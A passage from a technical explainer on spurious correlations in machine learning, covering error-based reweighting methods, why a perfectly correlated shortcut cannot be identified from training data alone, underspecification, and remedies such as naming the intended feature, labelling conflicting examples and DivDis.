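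For parity features, their results give a rough estimate of which feature a network learns first. If the intended feature depends on c positions, the shortcut on s positions and the whole input has n positions, then at the start of training the gradient for the shortcut is larger than the gradient for the intended feature by a factor of about

$$(2\lambda-1)\,n^{(c-s)/2}.$$

When counterexamples fall from 5% to zero, 2λ − 1 only rises from 0.9 to 1. Making rare counterexamples even rarer therefore hardly changes which feature the model learns first, and the difference in complexity between the features matters much more.

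After a network learns the shortcut, it learns the intended feature much more slowly if counterexamples are rare. Once part of the network predicts as well as the shortcut allows, the gradient for the intended feature is 4λ(1 − λ) times what it would be without the correlation, where λ is the fraction of training examples that match the shortcut. The network then gives the correct label a probability of λ on matching examples and 1 − λ on counterexamples, so it has little left to learn from the matching examples and few counterexamples to learn from. The gradient is 19% of its normal size at a counterexample rate of 5%, 4% at 1%, 0.4% at 0.1%, and zero when there are none. A first model should therefore follow an easy shortcut for longer when counterexamples are rare, which helps it misclassify them, even though they make up a smaller share of its mistakes.

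This only helps when the shortcut is much easier than the intended feature. Qiu and colleagues tested JTT and SPARE, a clustering method based on the same idea, on two harder data sets:

- "Hard staircase" has 60,000 examples, 10% of them counterexamples. The shortcut depends on 10 positions and the intended feature on 14.
- "Hard domino" has pairs of photographs. The intended feature is cat or dog, the shortcut is truck or car, and 5% of the examples are counterexamples.

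They paused the first model after every epoch and compared the images that each method selected with the true minority group. The Jaccard score, which is the number of images in both sets divided by the number in either, stayed below 0.5 at every epoch, so a better stopping time would not have helped. When they repeated the best selection in training, worst-group accuracy was 42% on hard staircase and 53% on hard domino, no better than before.

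A low Jaccard score doesn't always mean that a method will fail. On Waterbirds, the error set that Liu and colleagues found has a score of only about 0.31, but JTT still raised worst-group accuracy by 14 points. On hard staircase and hard domino, accuracy did not improve, even though hard staircase has about 6,000 counterexamples. The networks had also learned something about the intended feature. When Qiu and colleagues retrained only the last layer on balanced data, its correlation with the intended feature was 0.62 on hard staircase and 0.55 on hard domino, where 1 would be perfect. The methods failed because the networks learned both features at the same time, so their mistakes were never mostly counterexamples at any point in training.

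*The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness* (Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar difference between real data sets. It ranks training images by difficulty, using scores that researchers normally use to choose a small subset for training. One score, the forgetting score, counts how often a model learns an example during training and then gets it wrong again. The table compares the ranking's average precision at finding conflicting images with that of a random order.

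| Data set | Forgetting score | Random order |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 23.9% | 4.7% |
| UrbanCars, with the object next to the car as the shortcut | 13.8% | 5.0% |
| MetaShift, with the background as the shortcut | 35.9% | 30.4% |

Waterbirds and UrbanCars have almost the same share of conflicting images, but the score was about five times better than a random order on Waterbirds and less than three times better on UrbanCars. Such scores also tend to rank mislabelled images as difficult. When Dharmasiri and colleagues selected only the hardest few per cent of the data, leaving out the hardest 3% improved worst-group accuracy in several cases where it had been very low.

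How the first model is trained also matters. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) used four partly artificial image benchmarks with counterexample rates of 2.5% or 10%, and found that networks trained with higher learning rates relied less on the shortcut. Qiu and colleagues found that pretrained networks were also less sensitive to shortcuts. Both effects help the final model, but a first model that relies less on the shortcut would presumably produce a less useful error set.

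### What the methods return with no counterexamples

JTT's error set is empty if the correlation is complete, every label is correct, and the first model follows the background exactly. The second training run is then standard training. In practice, the error set will contain some images that are mislabeled or hard for other reasons, and JTT gives them extra weight just as it would counterexamples.

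Environment inference (EIIL) has no useful split to find. For a task with two classes, let m be the reference model's output on an example, with a positive sign if the classification is correct and a negative one if it is wrong. With the usual logistic loss, the example adds

$$-\frac{m}{1+e^{m}}$$

to the gradient that EIIL tries to make large. This is negative for every correctly classified example. If the model classifies the whole training set correctly, all the contributions have the same sign, so the sizes of the two environments' gradients add up to the same total however EIIL divides the examples. Its search then has nothing to improve. Whatever split it returns, a model that uses only the background passes the invariance test.

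If a few labels are wrong, the mislabelled images make positive contributions, and the total rises when EIIL separates them from the rest. One environment then consists of mislabelled images, whose labels match neither the bird nor the background. The invariance term would penalize the final model as much for using the bird as for using the background.

Almost all images in Zhao and Zhang's table would fall in the cells where prediction and label agree. Any others would be hard or mislabelled, and they would get the largest weights because the weight includes a squared term.

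Group DRO has a different weakness because it receives the groups as input rather than inferring them. With no counterexamples, the only groups left in Waterbirds are landbirds on land and waterbirds on water. These are the same as the two classes, so group DRO can only balance the model's loss between them.

### Waterbirds without its minority groups

*Diversify and Disambiguate* reports results for these methods on a version of Waterbirds whose training set contains only the two majority groups, but whose test set still contains all four groups.

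| Method | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 60.5% | 7.0% |
| JTT | 44.6% | 26.5% |
| Group DRO | 55.6% | 47.1% |
| Guessing | 50% | 50% |

All three methods did worse than guessing on the worst group. Group DRO came closest to chance, though its result varied by about nine points between runs. It probably gained from balancing the two classes, since it had no images where the bird and background didn't match.

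JTT's average accuracy was below 50%, and its error set may explain why. On the full training set, 136 of the 140 ordinary images that Liu and colleagues' first model misclassified were waterbirds on water. If JTT repeated those images 100 times in the reduced set, about 79% of the training data would be waterbirds, up from 23%. The final model would then tend to predict "waterbird", although most test images show landbirds.

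The JTT figures are uncertain because one of two tables in the paper seems to have its JTT row shifted by a column. The second table lists the same pair, 44.6% and 26.5%, as JTT's result on a version of CelebA, and it lists the first table's result for that version under another version of CelebA. The figures for standard training and group DRO match in both tables, so the 7.0% and 47.1% are more reliable than the 26.5%.

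The 7.0% also depends on more than the data. Kirichenko and colleagues got 38.4% from standard training on their own version of Waterbirds with a complete correlation. In *Diversify and Disambiguate* itself, an ensemble of two independently trained networks reached 34.8%.

The results were less extreme for some other shortcuts. On a version of CelebA where the label was whether the mouth was slightly open and the shortcut was lipstick, standard training reached 57.0% accuracy on the worst group and group DRO reached 59.3%. Lipstick may be less dominant in a photograph than a whole background, which would make the network more likely to learn the mouth as well.

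### When to treat a sparse set as complete

A practical rule is to treat the spurious correlation as complete if counterexamples are rarer than wrong labels and nobody can check the flagged examples by hand. At that rate, wrong labels make up more than half of even a perfect error set.

A developer can estimate the rates of wrong labels and counterexamples from one random audit. If two annotators check 1,000 bird photographs and find ten wrong labels and no counterexamples, the wrong-label rate is about 1% and, by the rule of three, the counterexample rate is below about 0.3%. Counterexamples would then make up at most about 23% of the error set, so the developer should treat the correlation as complete. If the annotators instead find 30 counterexamples and ten wrong labels, counterexamples would make up about 75% of the error set, and an error-based method is worth trying.

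Checking by hand can still find counterexamples because the error set is much smaller than the training set. In the first table, at p = 0.1%, a developer who looked at all 1,098 flagged images would find 99 counterexamples. Finding that many by random sampling would mean checking almost all 100,000 training images. After removing the mislabelled images, the developer has a clean set of counterexamples to use for training.

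She then needs enough counterexamples in each minority group. Delzer and Bender had eight training images per group, and retraining the last layer on them helped little. In Waterbirds, 56 images of waterbirds on land were enough for several methods that started from a pretrained network to exceed 85% accuracy on the worst group. With at most about 25 counterexamples per class on Corrupted CIFAR-10, the best method in the comparison reached only 55%. A few dozen verified counterexamples in the smallest group therefore seems a reasonable minimum, though this is a judgement from a few benchmarks, and harder tasks will need more. With fewer, she should treat the spurious correlation as complete during training and keep the counterexamples for testing the model.

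The rule assumes that labelling mistakes are random. If the background misleads the annotators, they will mislabel conflicting images more often than ordinary ones, and some counterexamples will get the label the shortcut predicts. Suppose 1% of the images conflict, and annotators mislabel half of those but only 1% of the ordinary images. The precision then falls from 50% to 34%. The audit should record the error rates for conflicting and ordinary images separately.

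The rule also assumes that the first model follows the shortcut. The developer can test this on the counterexamples from her audit, preferably after leaving them out of the model's training set so that it can't memorise them. If the model classifies many of them correctly, its mistakes won't include many of the other counterexamples, as on the hard staircase, and the training set may be too difficult for error-based methods even at a counterexample rate of 10%.

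## Why training data alone cannot expose a perfectly correlated shortcut

When a training set contains no counterexamples, no method can find the shortcut from that set alone. The argument for this compares two worlds in which different features determine the labels but the training sets are identical.

### Two worlds, one training set

Removing the minority groups from the Waterbirds training set leaves 4,555 images, whose labels could have been produced in two ways. In the *bird world*, the kind of bird determines every label, both in training and afterwards. In the *background world*, the background determines every label, as if the annotators had been recording habitat. The photographs are the same in both worlds. Let a(x) be the label that the bird indicates on image x, and b(x) the label that the background indicates.

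1. The correlation is complete, so a(x) = b(x) for every training image. Each image has the same label in both worlds, and the two training sets are identical.
2. A training method turns a training set, and perhaps some random numbers, into a model. With the same training set and the same random numbers, it produces the same model f in both worlds.
3. On a conflicting image, a(x) and b(x) differ. There are only two labels, so f(x) matches exactly one of them, and the model is right in one world and wrong in the other.
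4. Averaging over any collection C of conflicting images gives

$$\text{acc}_{\text{bird}}(C) + \text{acc}_{\text{background}}(C) = 100\%.$$

With more than two labels, the model can also give an answer that is wrong in both worlds, so the sum is at most 100%.

In *Diversify and Disambiguate*, a model given standard training on Waterbirds, with bird type and background completely correlated, classified 7.0% of its worst group correctly. If the labels had named the background instead of the bird, the training data would have been identical, and the model would have been right on 93.0% of those images. Group DRO's accuracy would have been 52.9% instead of 47.1%.

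Because the two accuracies add up to 100%, the lower one is never above 50%. Random guessing reaches 50% in both worlds, so no method can guarantee more than that on conflicting images. A validation set from the same source doesn't help, because its labels are the same in both worlds. Unlabelled photographs of waterbirds on land don't help either, because the two worlds differ only in the labels of conflicting images.

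The same holds for a detector, meaning any program that reads the training set and outputs which feature is the shortcut. Its output is the same in both worlds, so if it names the background, it is right in the bird world and wrong in the background world. It may be able to detect that bird and background always agree, as an annotator can by counting, but it can't determine which of the two the labels follow.

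The developer usually knows which feature the labels are meant to track, because she told the annotators what to label. But the 4,555 labelled images do not contain this information, so the training method can't use it unless she supplies it another way.

Inspecting the trained model doesn't avoid this problem. *Diversify and Disambiguate* describes two classifiers trained on images that each join a digit to a photograph. Heat maps show that one classifier focuses on the digit and the other on the photograph. The paper suggests that a person can pick the right classifier from one such pair of maps, using only the training data. But the person also has to know that the photograph is the intended feature. If it were the digit, the maps would be the same, but the other classifier would be right.

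### The set of equally good predictors

*Diversify and Disambiguate* expresses the problem with what it calls the ε-optimal set:

$$\mathcal{F}^{\varepsilon} = \{f \in \mathcal{F} : L_p(f) \le \varepsilon\}$$

Here F is the set of models available to the training method, and L_p(f) is the expected loss of model f on data like the training data. If the loss is the error rate, each model in the set is wrong on at most a share ε of such data, so any two disagree on at most 2ε of it. With ε = 1%, they would differ on at most about 20 images in a validation set of 1,000.

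On the full Waterbirds data, the background rule has a 5% error rate, so it is outside the set for any ε below 5%. Without the minority groups, it is in the set even for ε = 0, as are the bird rule and at least two others. The table shows how often each rule is correct on conflicting images, assuming equal numbers of landbirds on water and waterbirds on land.

| The rule predicts "waterbird" if the picture contains | Right in the bird world | Right in the background world |
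|---|---|---|
| A waterbird | 100% | 0% |
| Water | 0% | 100% |
| A waterbird or water | 50% | 50% |
| A waterbird and water | 50% | 50% |

Usually, many different classifiers fit such training data. In an artificial example from the same paper, each input is a point on a plane. The training points of one class lie in the upper left quarter and those of the other in the lower right. A vertical line through the centre separates the classes perfectly, and so does a horizontal line or any rising line through the centre. A network trained to find 20 different straight boundaries found ones across this whole range. Existing methods learn the diagonal, which is right on about half of the points in the two quarters without training data, whether the horizontal or the vertical position sets the labels.

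One response is to train many different models that all fit the training data, hoping that one of them correctly labels the conflicting images. Benoit and colleagues prove that variety alone does not guarantee this. For n test images and two labels, there can be 2n − 1 models that all fit the training data, with any two disagreeing on at least half of the test images, but no model labeling more than half of them correctly.

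Training several models to disagree does not guarantee that any of them learns the right rule. Suppose there are four photographs of waterbirds on land. Six models each label a different pair of them "waterbird", and a seventh labels none of them "waterbird". Any two of these seven models agree on at most two photographs, yet none is right on more than two. In practice, such methods work because the network is already more likely to learn some rules than others.

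D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many models with similar accuracy on held-out data. One of their examples is a standard epidemic model, in which β is the rate at which infected people pass on the disease and D is the number of days they stay infectious. While almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, so early case counts determine only this difference.

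Suppose infections grow at a rate of 0.1 a day. The values β = 0.6 and D = 2 fit this, and so do β = 0.15 and D = 20. With the first pair, about 1.5% of the population is infected at the epidemic's peak, and with the second, about 30%. Medical data on how long patients stay infectious would help choose between the pairs, but counting the early cases more carefully would not.

### Models that match on held-out data and differ elsewhere

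D'Amour and colleagues also looked for this in the image and language models of the time. They trained 50 ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet, changing only the random seed, which determines arbitrary details such as the starting weights. On average, the networks classified 75.9% of the standard validation images correctly, with a standard deviation of 0.11 points. On heavily pixelated copies of those images, the average was 19.7% and the standard deviation 2.4 points, more than 20 times as large. A network's accuracy on ordinary images was a weak predictor of its accuracy on corrupted ones.

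In their second experiment, the researchers trained the language model BERT from scratch on unlabelled text five times, with different seeds. They then fine-tuned each copy 20 times on labelled examples to work out which noun a pronoun refers to. All 100 fine-tuned models were between 96.0% and 96.5% accurate. The researchers then gave them sentences in which a pronoun could refer to a profession or to someone else. The wording always determined the correct answer, but a model could also use a stereotype about the profession.

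For each profession, the researchers measured how much a model's answer changed with the pronoun's gender and compared this with the share of women in that profession in the United States. The correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51 across the 100 models and was almost unrelated to their accuracy. A developer who kept the most accurate model would therefore have left its reliance on the stereotype almost to chance.

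These training sets were not clean cases of complete correlation, so the experiments show how much models with near-equal performance can differ, and the two-worlds argument does not depend on them. The experiments probably understate the differences, because D'Amour and colleagues mostly changed only the random seed and expect that varying other choices, such as the learning rate, would reveal more.

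D'Amour and colleagues distinguish such failures from cases in which the shortcut improves accuracy on held-out data, as colour does in Colored MNIST. In those cases, every model trained in the same way should have the same defect. In an underspecified problem, the training data does not contain enough information to distinguish the rules. D'Amour and colleagues compare this to a lack of positivity, which in causal inference means that some combination of conditions never occurs. In Waterbirds, the missing combinations would be the two empty cells.

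### Simplicity and pretraining

Networks tend to learn simple rules, and pretraining makes some features easier to use than others. These biases come from the network's design or from earlier data, not from the training set, and they can favour either the intended feature or the shortcut. In the two-worlds argument, a network biased towards using birds rather than backgrounds will do well in the bird world but equally badly in the background world.

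In *Predicting is not Understanding*, Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022) used images made of four tiles: a handwritten digit, a house number, a piece of clothing, and a car or truck. In training, all four tiles matched the label. Each of four test sets kept the link for one tile and randomised the other three. A network trained in the standard way scored 99.8% when the handwritten digit determined the label and about 50% on the other three test sets, so its preference for simple features helped on only one of the four.

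Its average over the four test sets was 62.5%. A single model could average at most 68.75%, by giving the answer that most of the tiles indicate. Teney and colleagues report an average of 85.4% for their method, but they trained several models and chose the best one separately for each test set. They acknowledge that this assumes perfect selection.

Pretraining on ImageNet helped Kirichenko and colleagues' network recognise birds despite a complete correlation. But Benoit and colleagues found that the best choice of network and pretraining varied between data sets. On Waterbirds with a complete correlation and on a collection of photographs of everyday objects, the second-best choice was 10 to 20 points behind the best, and accuracy on ImageNet did not reliably predict which choice would be best.

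In another experiment, they made two networks prefer different rules for the same data. They divided the ten kinds of object in CIFAR-10 into two classes and kept only the training images on which this true labelling agreed with two others, one that a simple fully connected network tends to learn and one that a ResNet-18 tends to learn. All three labellings therefore fitted the training set perfectly.

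They then used D-BAT, which trains one model in the standard way and a second to fit the same labels while predicting different labels from the first on extra unlabelled images. They used two versions of these images. In each, the true labels were the opposite of one network's preferred labelling and unrelated to the other's.

| Labelling that the true labels contradict in the unlabelled images | Fully connected network | ResNet-18 |
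|---|---|---|
| The one the fully connected network prefers | 89.2% | 56.7% |
| The one the ResNet-18 prefers | 55.4% | 77.0% |

Neither network was better in general. A developer can measure which features a pretrained model tends to use, as researchers have done for language models, but she still has to know whether those features are the intended ones.

### Correlations that are almost exact

Another objection is that real correlations are never perfect, so a large collection will include a duck in a meadow, and we can tell from its label which rule is right.

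It will, if the developer can assume something about labelling mistakes. Suppose she finds m conflicting images and k of them have labels that match the bird. In the bird world, the other m − k labels are mistakes, and in the background world the k labels are. If annotators make mistakes independently at a rate e, the observed labels are more likely in the bird world than in the background world by a factor of

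$$\left(\frac{1-e}{e}\right)^{2k-m}.$$

With e = 1% and three conflicting images that all have the bird's label, the factor is 99³, or almost a million, so three such images would be enough to tell whether the label follows the bird or the shortcut.

But the conflict between bird and background may itself cause mistakes. Annotators in the background world who are supposed to record habitat might see a duck in a meadow and write "water" out of habit. If they always did this, the three labels would be the same as those from careful annotators in the bird world, and the data would fit both worlds equally well. To choose between them, the developer has to assume that annotators label conflicting images correctly more often than not. This assumption is reasonable when experts identify birds, but much less safe when people judge something that the shortcut imitates well.

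The calculation also assumes that someone has found the conflicting images and identified both features in them. A program given only a list of the examples a first model gets wrong can't do this, and when conflicting images are rarer than wrong labels, most of the examples on that list are mislabeled.

### More data of the same kind

An empty cell is a sampling zero if the collection procedure could have filled it, and more data will eventually do so. If one image in a million is a counterexample, a training set of 100,000 images has a 90% chance of containing none, while a set of three million has a 5% chance. A structural zero stays empty however much data the developer collects, so the two worlds produce the same training set at any size. Teney and colleagues also conclude that simply scaling up data and networks can't supply the missing knowledge of the task.

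Data from several sources doesn't help either if the correlation is complete in all of them. *Counterfactual Supervision-based Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022) gives an example with two training environments. The intended feature takes the values −4, −3, −2, 2, 3 and 4, and its sign determines the label. The shortcut is −1 or 1 in the first environment and −0.5 or 0.5 in the second, and its sign always matches the label.

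The shortcut's size differs between the two environments, but a classifier that uses only its sign makes no mistakes in either, so invariant risk minimisation allows this classifier. Adding a penalty on the information a feature carries does not rule it out, because the shortcut takes only two values in each environment and the intended feature takes six. The classifier gets every example wrong in a third environment.

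Larger and more varied training sets do help in other ways. D'Amour and colleagues repeated their ImageNet experiment with 30 larger networks pretrained on 300 million images. These networks classified 55.5% of the pixelated images correctly, compared with 19.7% for the ResNet-50s. But they still differed from one another in ways that ordinary validation images did not reveal. The standard deviation of their accuracy was 1.9 percentage points on images with strongly altered contrast, compared with 0.09 on ordinary images.

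A collection that large may also contain the missing combination, in which case the correlation is no longer complete. Detecting the shortcut then depends on whether the labels on those few examples are reliable.

### What the argument does not show

A model trained on a complete correlation does not necessarily learn the shortcut. Its accuracies on conflicting examples in the two worlds add up to 100%, but any split is possible, including 100% in the world the developer cares about.

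*Diversify and Disambiguate* reports widely varying results for standard training on the data sets below, each with every conflicting example removed from training. The last column shows how often the same model would be right on the same images if the labels had followed the shortcut, assuming that the two features conflict in the worst group.

| Intended feature | Shortcut | Worst-group accuracy | Accuracy if labels followed the shortcut |
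|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of bird | Background | 7.0% | 93.0% |
| Heavy make-up | Big lips | 23.0% | 77.0% |
| Attractive (as annotators judged it) | Smiling | 41.1% | 58.9% |
| Mouth slightly open | Lipstick | 57.0% | 43.0% |
| Wavy hair | High cheekbones | 71.9% | 28.1% |

The model trained to detect wavy hair seems to have learned mostly the hair, probably because hair is easier to see in a photograph than cheekbones. Its developer would have been fairly lucky, but she could not have discovered this from the training set or from validation data with the same correlation.

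The argument also does not show that the shortcut will do harm. If bird and background always agree wherever people use the model, both rules give the same answers.

Finally, learning the intended feature need not conflict with fitting the training data. It does in Colored MNIST, where a model that uses shape instead of colour loses ten points of accuracy on the pooled training data. With a complete correlation, however, the bird rule fits the labels as well as the background rule does, so a developer who can get the model to use the bird loses no accuracy on held-out data. D'Amour and colleagues report a preliminary result of this kind for a model that predicts kidney injury from hospital records. The original model relied partly on the time of day when staff ordered tests. A version trained without the timestamps predicted kidney injury just as well on held-out patients.

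## What information resolves a complete correlation

When a shortcut is completely correlated with the intended feature, the labelled data fit both equally well, so the information that distinguishes them has to come from outside that data. A sentence that names the intended feature can be enough. Other remedies need new labels, new unlabelled examples or a person who can interpret what happens inside a model. If the developer adds nothing, the model still learns some rule, and a 2026 experiment suggests that which rule it learns is fairly predictable.

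### What a model learns if nobody adds information

The researchers trained classifiers on pairs of text features that always occurred together. For example, they trained one to separate Spanish code from English prose, then tested it on Spanish prose and English code, where the two features imply different labels. They used 37 features, ranging from the language of a passage to whether it contains lies, and could build 663 of the 666 possible pairs. They trained on each pair in both directions, so another classifier separated English code from Spanish prose. This gave 1,326 training sets, all with a complete correlation.

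They built the classifiers on Qwen3-1.7B, a small open language model, in two ways. For *fine-tuning*, they continued training the whole model on the labelled passages. For a *probe*, they left the model unchanged and trained a linear classifier on its activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing a passage.

To see which feature a classifier followed, they took the conflicting passages and compared the probabilities it gave to the two labels. Let D(A, B) be the average logarithm of the odds in favour of the label that feature A indicates, so that D is positive if the classifier follows A and negative if it follows B. They found that one number per feature, its *strength* s, predicts this fairly well:

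$$D(A,B) \approx s_A - s_B$$

Similarly, the difference between two chess players' ratings predicts the result of a game between them. To test the formula, the researchers left out one pair at a time and estimated the strengths from the remaining pairs. The formula correctly predicted the winning feature in 92.4% of pairs for fine-tuning and 96.5% for probes.

Features that affect a whole passage, such as its language or the replacement of letters with digits, were among the strongest. Lying, harmful advice and sycophancy (going along with a user's mistaken claim) were among the weakest. In one test, the emotional training passages contained lies and the neutral ones were true. The fine-tuned model then read a neutral passage claiming that an Emperor Neptune VII had installed engines under the Atlantic to drive the tides. Every sentence was false, but the model gave the passage the same label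 as the neutral, true ones, with odds of about 270 to 1. A lie detector trained on data in which lies coincide with a particular style will probably detect the style instead.

For probes, a short calculation explains why one number per feature works. Let v_A be the difference that feature A makes to the average activations of a passage, and v_B the difference that feature B makes. Around a common centre c, the passages of the two classes lie at c + (v_A + v_B)/2 and c − (v_A + v_B)/2, so a simple probe scores passages along the direction v_A + v_B. A conflicting passage lies at c + (v_A − v_B)/2, and its score relative to the centre is

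$$(v_A+v_B)\cdot\tfrac{1}{2}(v_A-v_B) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\lVert v_A\rVert^2-\lVert v_B\rVert^2\right).$$

The probe therefore follows whichever feature changes the activations more. The size of that change was much worse at predicting what a fine-tuned model learned.

One number per feature does not fully predict what a fine-tuned model learns. The model learned mood when confident passages were happy and hedged passages were sad, but it learned confidence when the pairing was reversed. When two features were about equally strong, about 40% of the fine-tuning runs produced a model that gave nearly every passage the same label.

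The researchers designed the experiments, but an automated AI system carried out most of them, and nobody reviewed the code in detail. They think the overall story has about an 80% chance of being correct, but that at least one of their conclusions is probably wrong. Their biggest concern is the passages, which language models wrote and checked. The ranking also did not fully hold when they extended the test from two features to six.

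A feature's strength doesn't indicate whether the developer intended it. But she could use strength to judge when she needs a remedy, since a model will almost always rely on a strong shortcut over a weak intended feature.

### Naming the intended feature

The easiest remedy is to tell the model what the label means. In the same experiment, the researchers put an instruction before each passage, such as one to classify it by how many specific figures it contains and ignore everything else. They compared the results with those from a neutral prompt of the same form.

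In fine-tuning, the instruction moved the classifier towards the named feature in the large majority of the 1,326 cases. When the classifier would otherwise have favored the other feature, the instruction usually still moved it towards the named one, though not always far enough to switch features. The classifier relied less on some of the strongest features when the prompt named them, probably because there was little room for it to rely on them more. On a larger model, with 27 billion parameters, naming the feature worked even for lying.

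The instruction had little effect on the probes. It changed the model's answers but barely changed the activations of the passage, which are the only input to a probe that averages them.

The developer's instruction specifies the feature, and the model interprets the words using its earlier training on text. A model that has no good representation of lying can't use the instruction. An ordinary image classifier can't use it either, because it doesn't read instructions.

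To confirm that naming worked, the developer needs at least a few conflicting examples.

### Labelling a few conflicting examples

Each reliable label on a photograph where the intended feature and the shortcut conflict, such as a duck in a meadow, is evidence for one rule and against the other. Someone has to find or make such a photograph, and someone who can recognise the intended feature has to label it. If the shortcut also misleads the labeller, as tampered measurements can, the new labels will support the shortcut.

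One label is enough to choose between two rules, but in standard training one image among thousands barely affects the model. *Diversify and Disambiguate* compares how many labels different methods need. On the versions of Waterbirds and CelebA without minority groups, it gives each method between 4 and 128 labelled examples from data in which the correlation does not hold.

One method adds conflicting images to the training set and trains in the standard way. Deep feature reweighting (DFR), which retrains only the last layer, needed considerably fewer labels. But DivDis, the method the paper introduces, did better with 4 labels than either of these did with 128. Standard training and DFR use the new labels to teach the model a rule, whereas DivDis first learns two candidate rules, then uses the labels only to choose between them.

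The comparison favours DivDis in one respect, because it also learned its candidates from the unlabelled photographs of the original Waterbirds validation set. In these roughly 1,200 photographs, each kind of bird appears equally often on land and on water. A developer who has only the labelled examples can't use DivDis in this way.

When counterexamples were added in the experiment with text features, their number mattered, not their share of the training set, for both fine-tuning and probes. This seems to conflict with the analysis by Qiu and colleagues, in which training pushes a network less towards the intended feature when counterexamples are a smaller share of the data. But their analysis concerns a network that still has to learn the intended feature, while a pretrained language model already represents many features and mainly has to learn which one the label follows. If the finding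 holds up, a developer who fine-tunes such a model would not need more counterexamples just because her training set grew.

The training data must contain both kinds of conflict, waterbirds on land and landbirds on water, because otherwise a mixed rule such as "waterbird or water" still fits every label. When the researchers added only one kind, the classifier still handled the missing combination correctly in 69% of the 663 pairs. It consistently failed when the shortcut was stronger than the intended feature by more than about 12.7 on the log-odds scale, and most of these failures involved behaviours such as lying. When the shortcut was digits replacing letters throughout the text, the added examples had little effect.

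### Unlabelled conflicting examples and a choice between candidates

A training method can use unlabelled photographs of waterbirds on land to find where the possible rules disagree, although the photographs can't show which rule is right. DivDis uses such photographs to produce two candidate rules, and then needs very little information to choose one.

It trains a single network with two output layers, or *heads*, that share all the earlier layers. Each head has to predict the training labels correctly. On the unlabelled images, the training also penalises the *mutual information* between the heads' predictions, which measures how much one prediction reveals about the other. For heads i and j, the total loss is

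$$\sum_i \mathcal{L}_{\text{label}}(f_i) + \lambda_1\sum_{i\neq j} I(\hat y_i;\hat y_j) + \lambda_2\sum_i \mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}}(f_i).$$

The last term penalises a head if the proportions of labels it predicts are very different from those the developer expects, which keeps the head from giving nearly every unlabelled image the same label.

The method minimises the mutual information between the two heads' predictions rather than rewarding disagreement, because a head that always predicts the opposite of the other would disagree completely while using the same feature. Suppose the unlabelled set contains all four combinations of bird and background equally often. Two heads that both follow the background have a mutual information of 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2), and so do two heads that always give opposite answers. If one head follows the bird and the other the background, their mutual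 information is zero, the lowest possible value.

The penalty also discourages some mixed rules. The pair "waterbird or water" and "waterbird and water" fits all the training labels and disagrees on every conflicting image, but its mutual information is about 0.085 rather than zero. The last term of the loss also penalizes this pair, since one rule predicts "waterbird" for three quarters of the images and the other for one quarter. But the loss can't exclude every unhelpful pair. Two heads could each follow the bird on half of the conflicting images and the background on the other half, and still have a mutual information of zero. The method therefore relies on single-feature rules being easier for the network to learn than mixed ones.

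In a simple artificial example, both heads first learned similar rules and diverged only later in training. The table compares the worst-group accuracy, in per cent, of DivDis and standard training on versions of the data sets without minority groups.

| Intended feature | Shortcut | Standard training | DivDis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of bird | Background | 7.0 | 82.4 |
| Relation between two sentences | Negation words | 22.8 | 71.5 |
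| Heavy make-up | Big lips | 23.0 | 73.5 |
| Attractive | Smiling | 41.1 | 68.5 |
| Mouth slightly open | Lipstick | 57.0 | 85.6 |
| Wavy hair | High cheekbones | 71.9 | 67.1 |

DivDis gained most where the shortcut had dominated. It lost about five points on wavy hair, where the model from standard training had already learned mostly the intended feature. Selection also isn't enough without good candidates. When the same selection step was applied to two networks trained independently in the standard way, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was only 36.0%.

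DivDis reached 82.4% using 16 labels as well as unlabelled data. It used the labels to choose the better of its two heads, and requested them for the images on which the heads disagreed most. Choosing between two heads takes one bit of information. On images that join a digit to a photograph of a car or truck, one label requested this way was enough to choose the better head, compared with about 32 for randomly chosen images.

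The paper also gives a bound for random labels. If there are N heads and the best one's error rate is lower than the next best's by Δ, then

$$m = \frac{2(\ln 2N - \ln q)}{\Delta^2}$$

labels are enough to choose the best head, except with probability q. If one head is wrong on 10% of the images and the other on 50%, a developer needs about 55 random labels for 95% confidence. With a gap of only 20 points, she needs about 220. These are worst-case figures, and labels for images on which the heads disagree are worth more.

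She needs more of those labels if they are less reliable. If experts mislabel 10% of the conflicting images, and their errors are independent, she will choose the wrong candidate 10% of the time using one label and 2.8% of the time using the majority of three. This assumes that one candidate follows the bird and the other follows the background.

Benoit and colleagues found that methods which look for diverse rules are also highly sensitive to the unlabelled data they use to find them. They describe this data by its *spurious ratio*, the share of examples on which the shortcut gives the same answer as the intended rule. The ratio is 1 for a complete correlation, 0.5 if the shortcut predicts nothing (with two equally common labels) and 0 if it is always wrong.

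DivDis shows why. At a ratio of 0.5, the bird rule and the background rule have zero mutual information. At 0.95, their mutual information is about 0.49, and the heads can lower it only by also disagreeing on ordinary images, where they are supposed to match the training labels. D-BAT, introduced in *Agree to Disagree* (2022), suits a ratio close to 0, because its second model has to contradict the first. Unlabelled photographs from the same source as the training set will often have a ratio near 1, so a developer should audit a sample before using them.

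Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, also address complete correlations by learning a set of concepts instead of a single rule. As the title suggests, the concepts need to disagree on only some inputs. This should help when few of the unlabelled inputs are conflicting, because two good rules ought to agree on all the others. But learning a set of concepts still doesn't determine which one the developer intended.

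The intended feature might also be missing from the set. *Diversify and Disambiguate* tested its method on the four-tile images of Teney and colleagues. With four heads, the best head for each tile scored 99.4% on the handwritten digit, 75.1% on the house number and 66.1% on the clothing, but only 53.4% on the car or truck. A model trained directly on cars and trucks would reach 68.7%. If the vehicle were the intended feature, even the best of the four heads would do little better than guessing.

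### A person judging internal features

A developer with no conflicting examples can still look at what a model uses. Suppose she wants a classifier to tell nurses from professors by their biographies, but every nurse in her training set is a woman and every professor is a man. She can use a tool such as a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a language model's activations into many separate features. By reading the passages that activate each feature most, she might find one for female pronouns and another for hospital work. She can then switch off the gender features so that the classifier has to rely on the rest.

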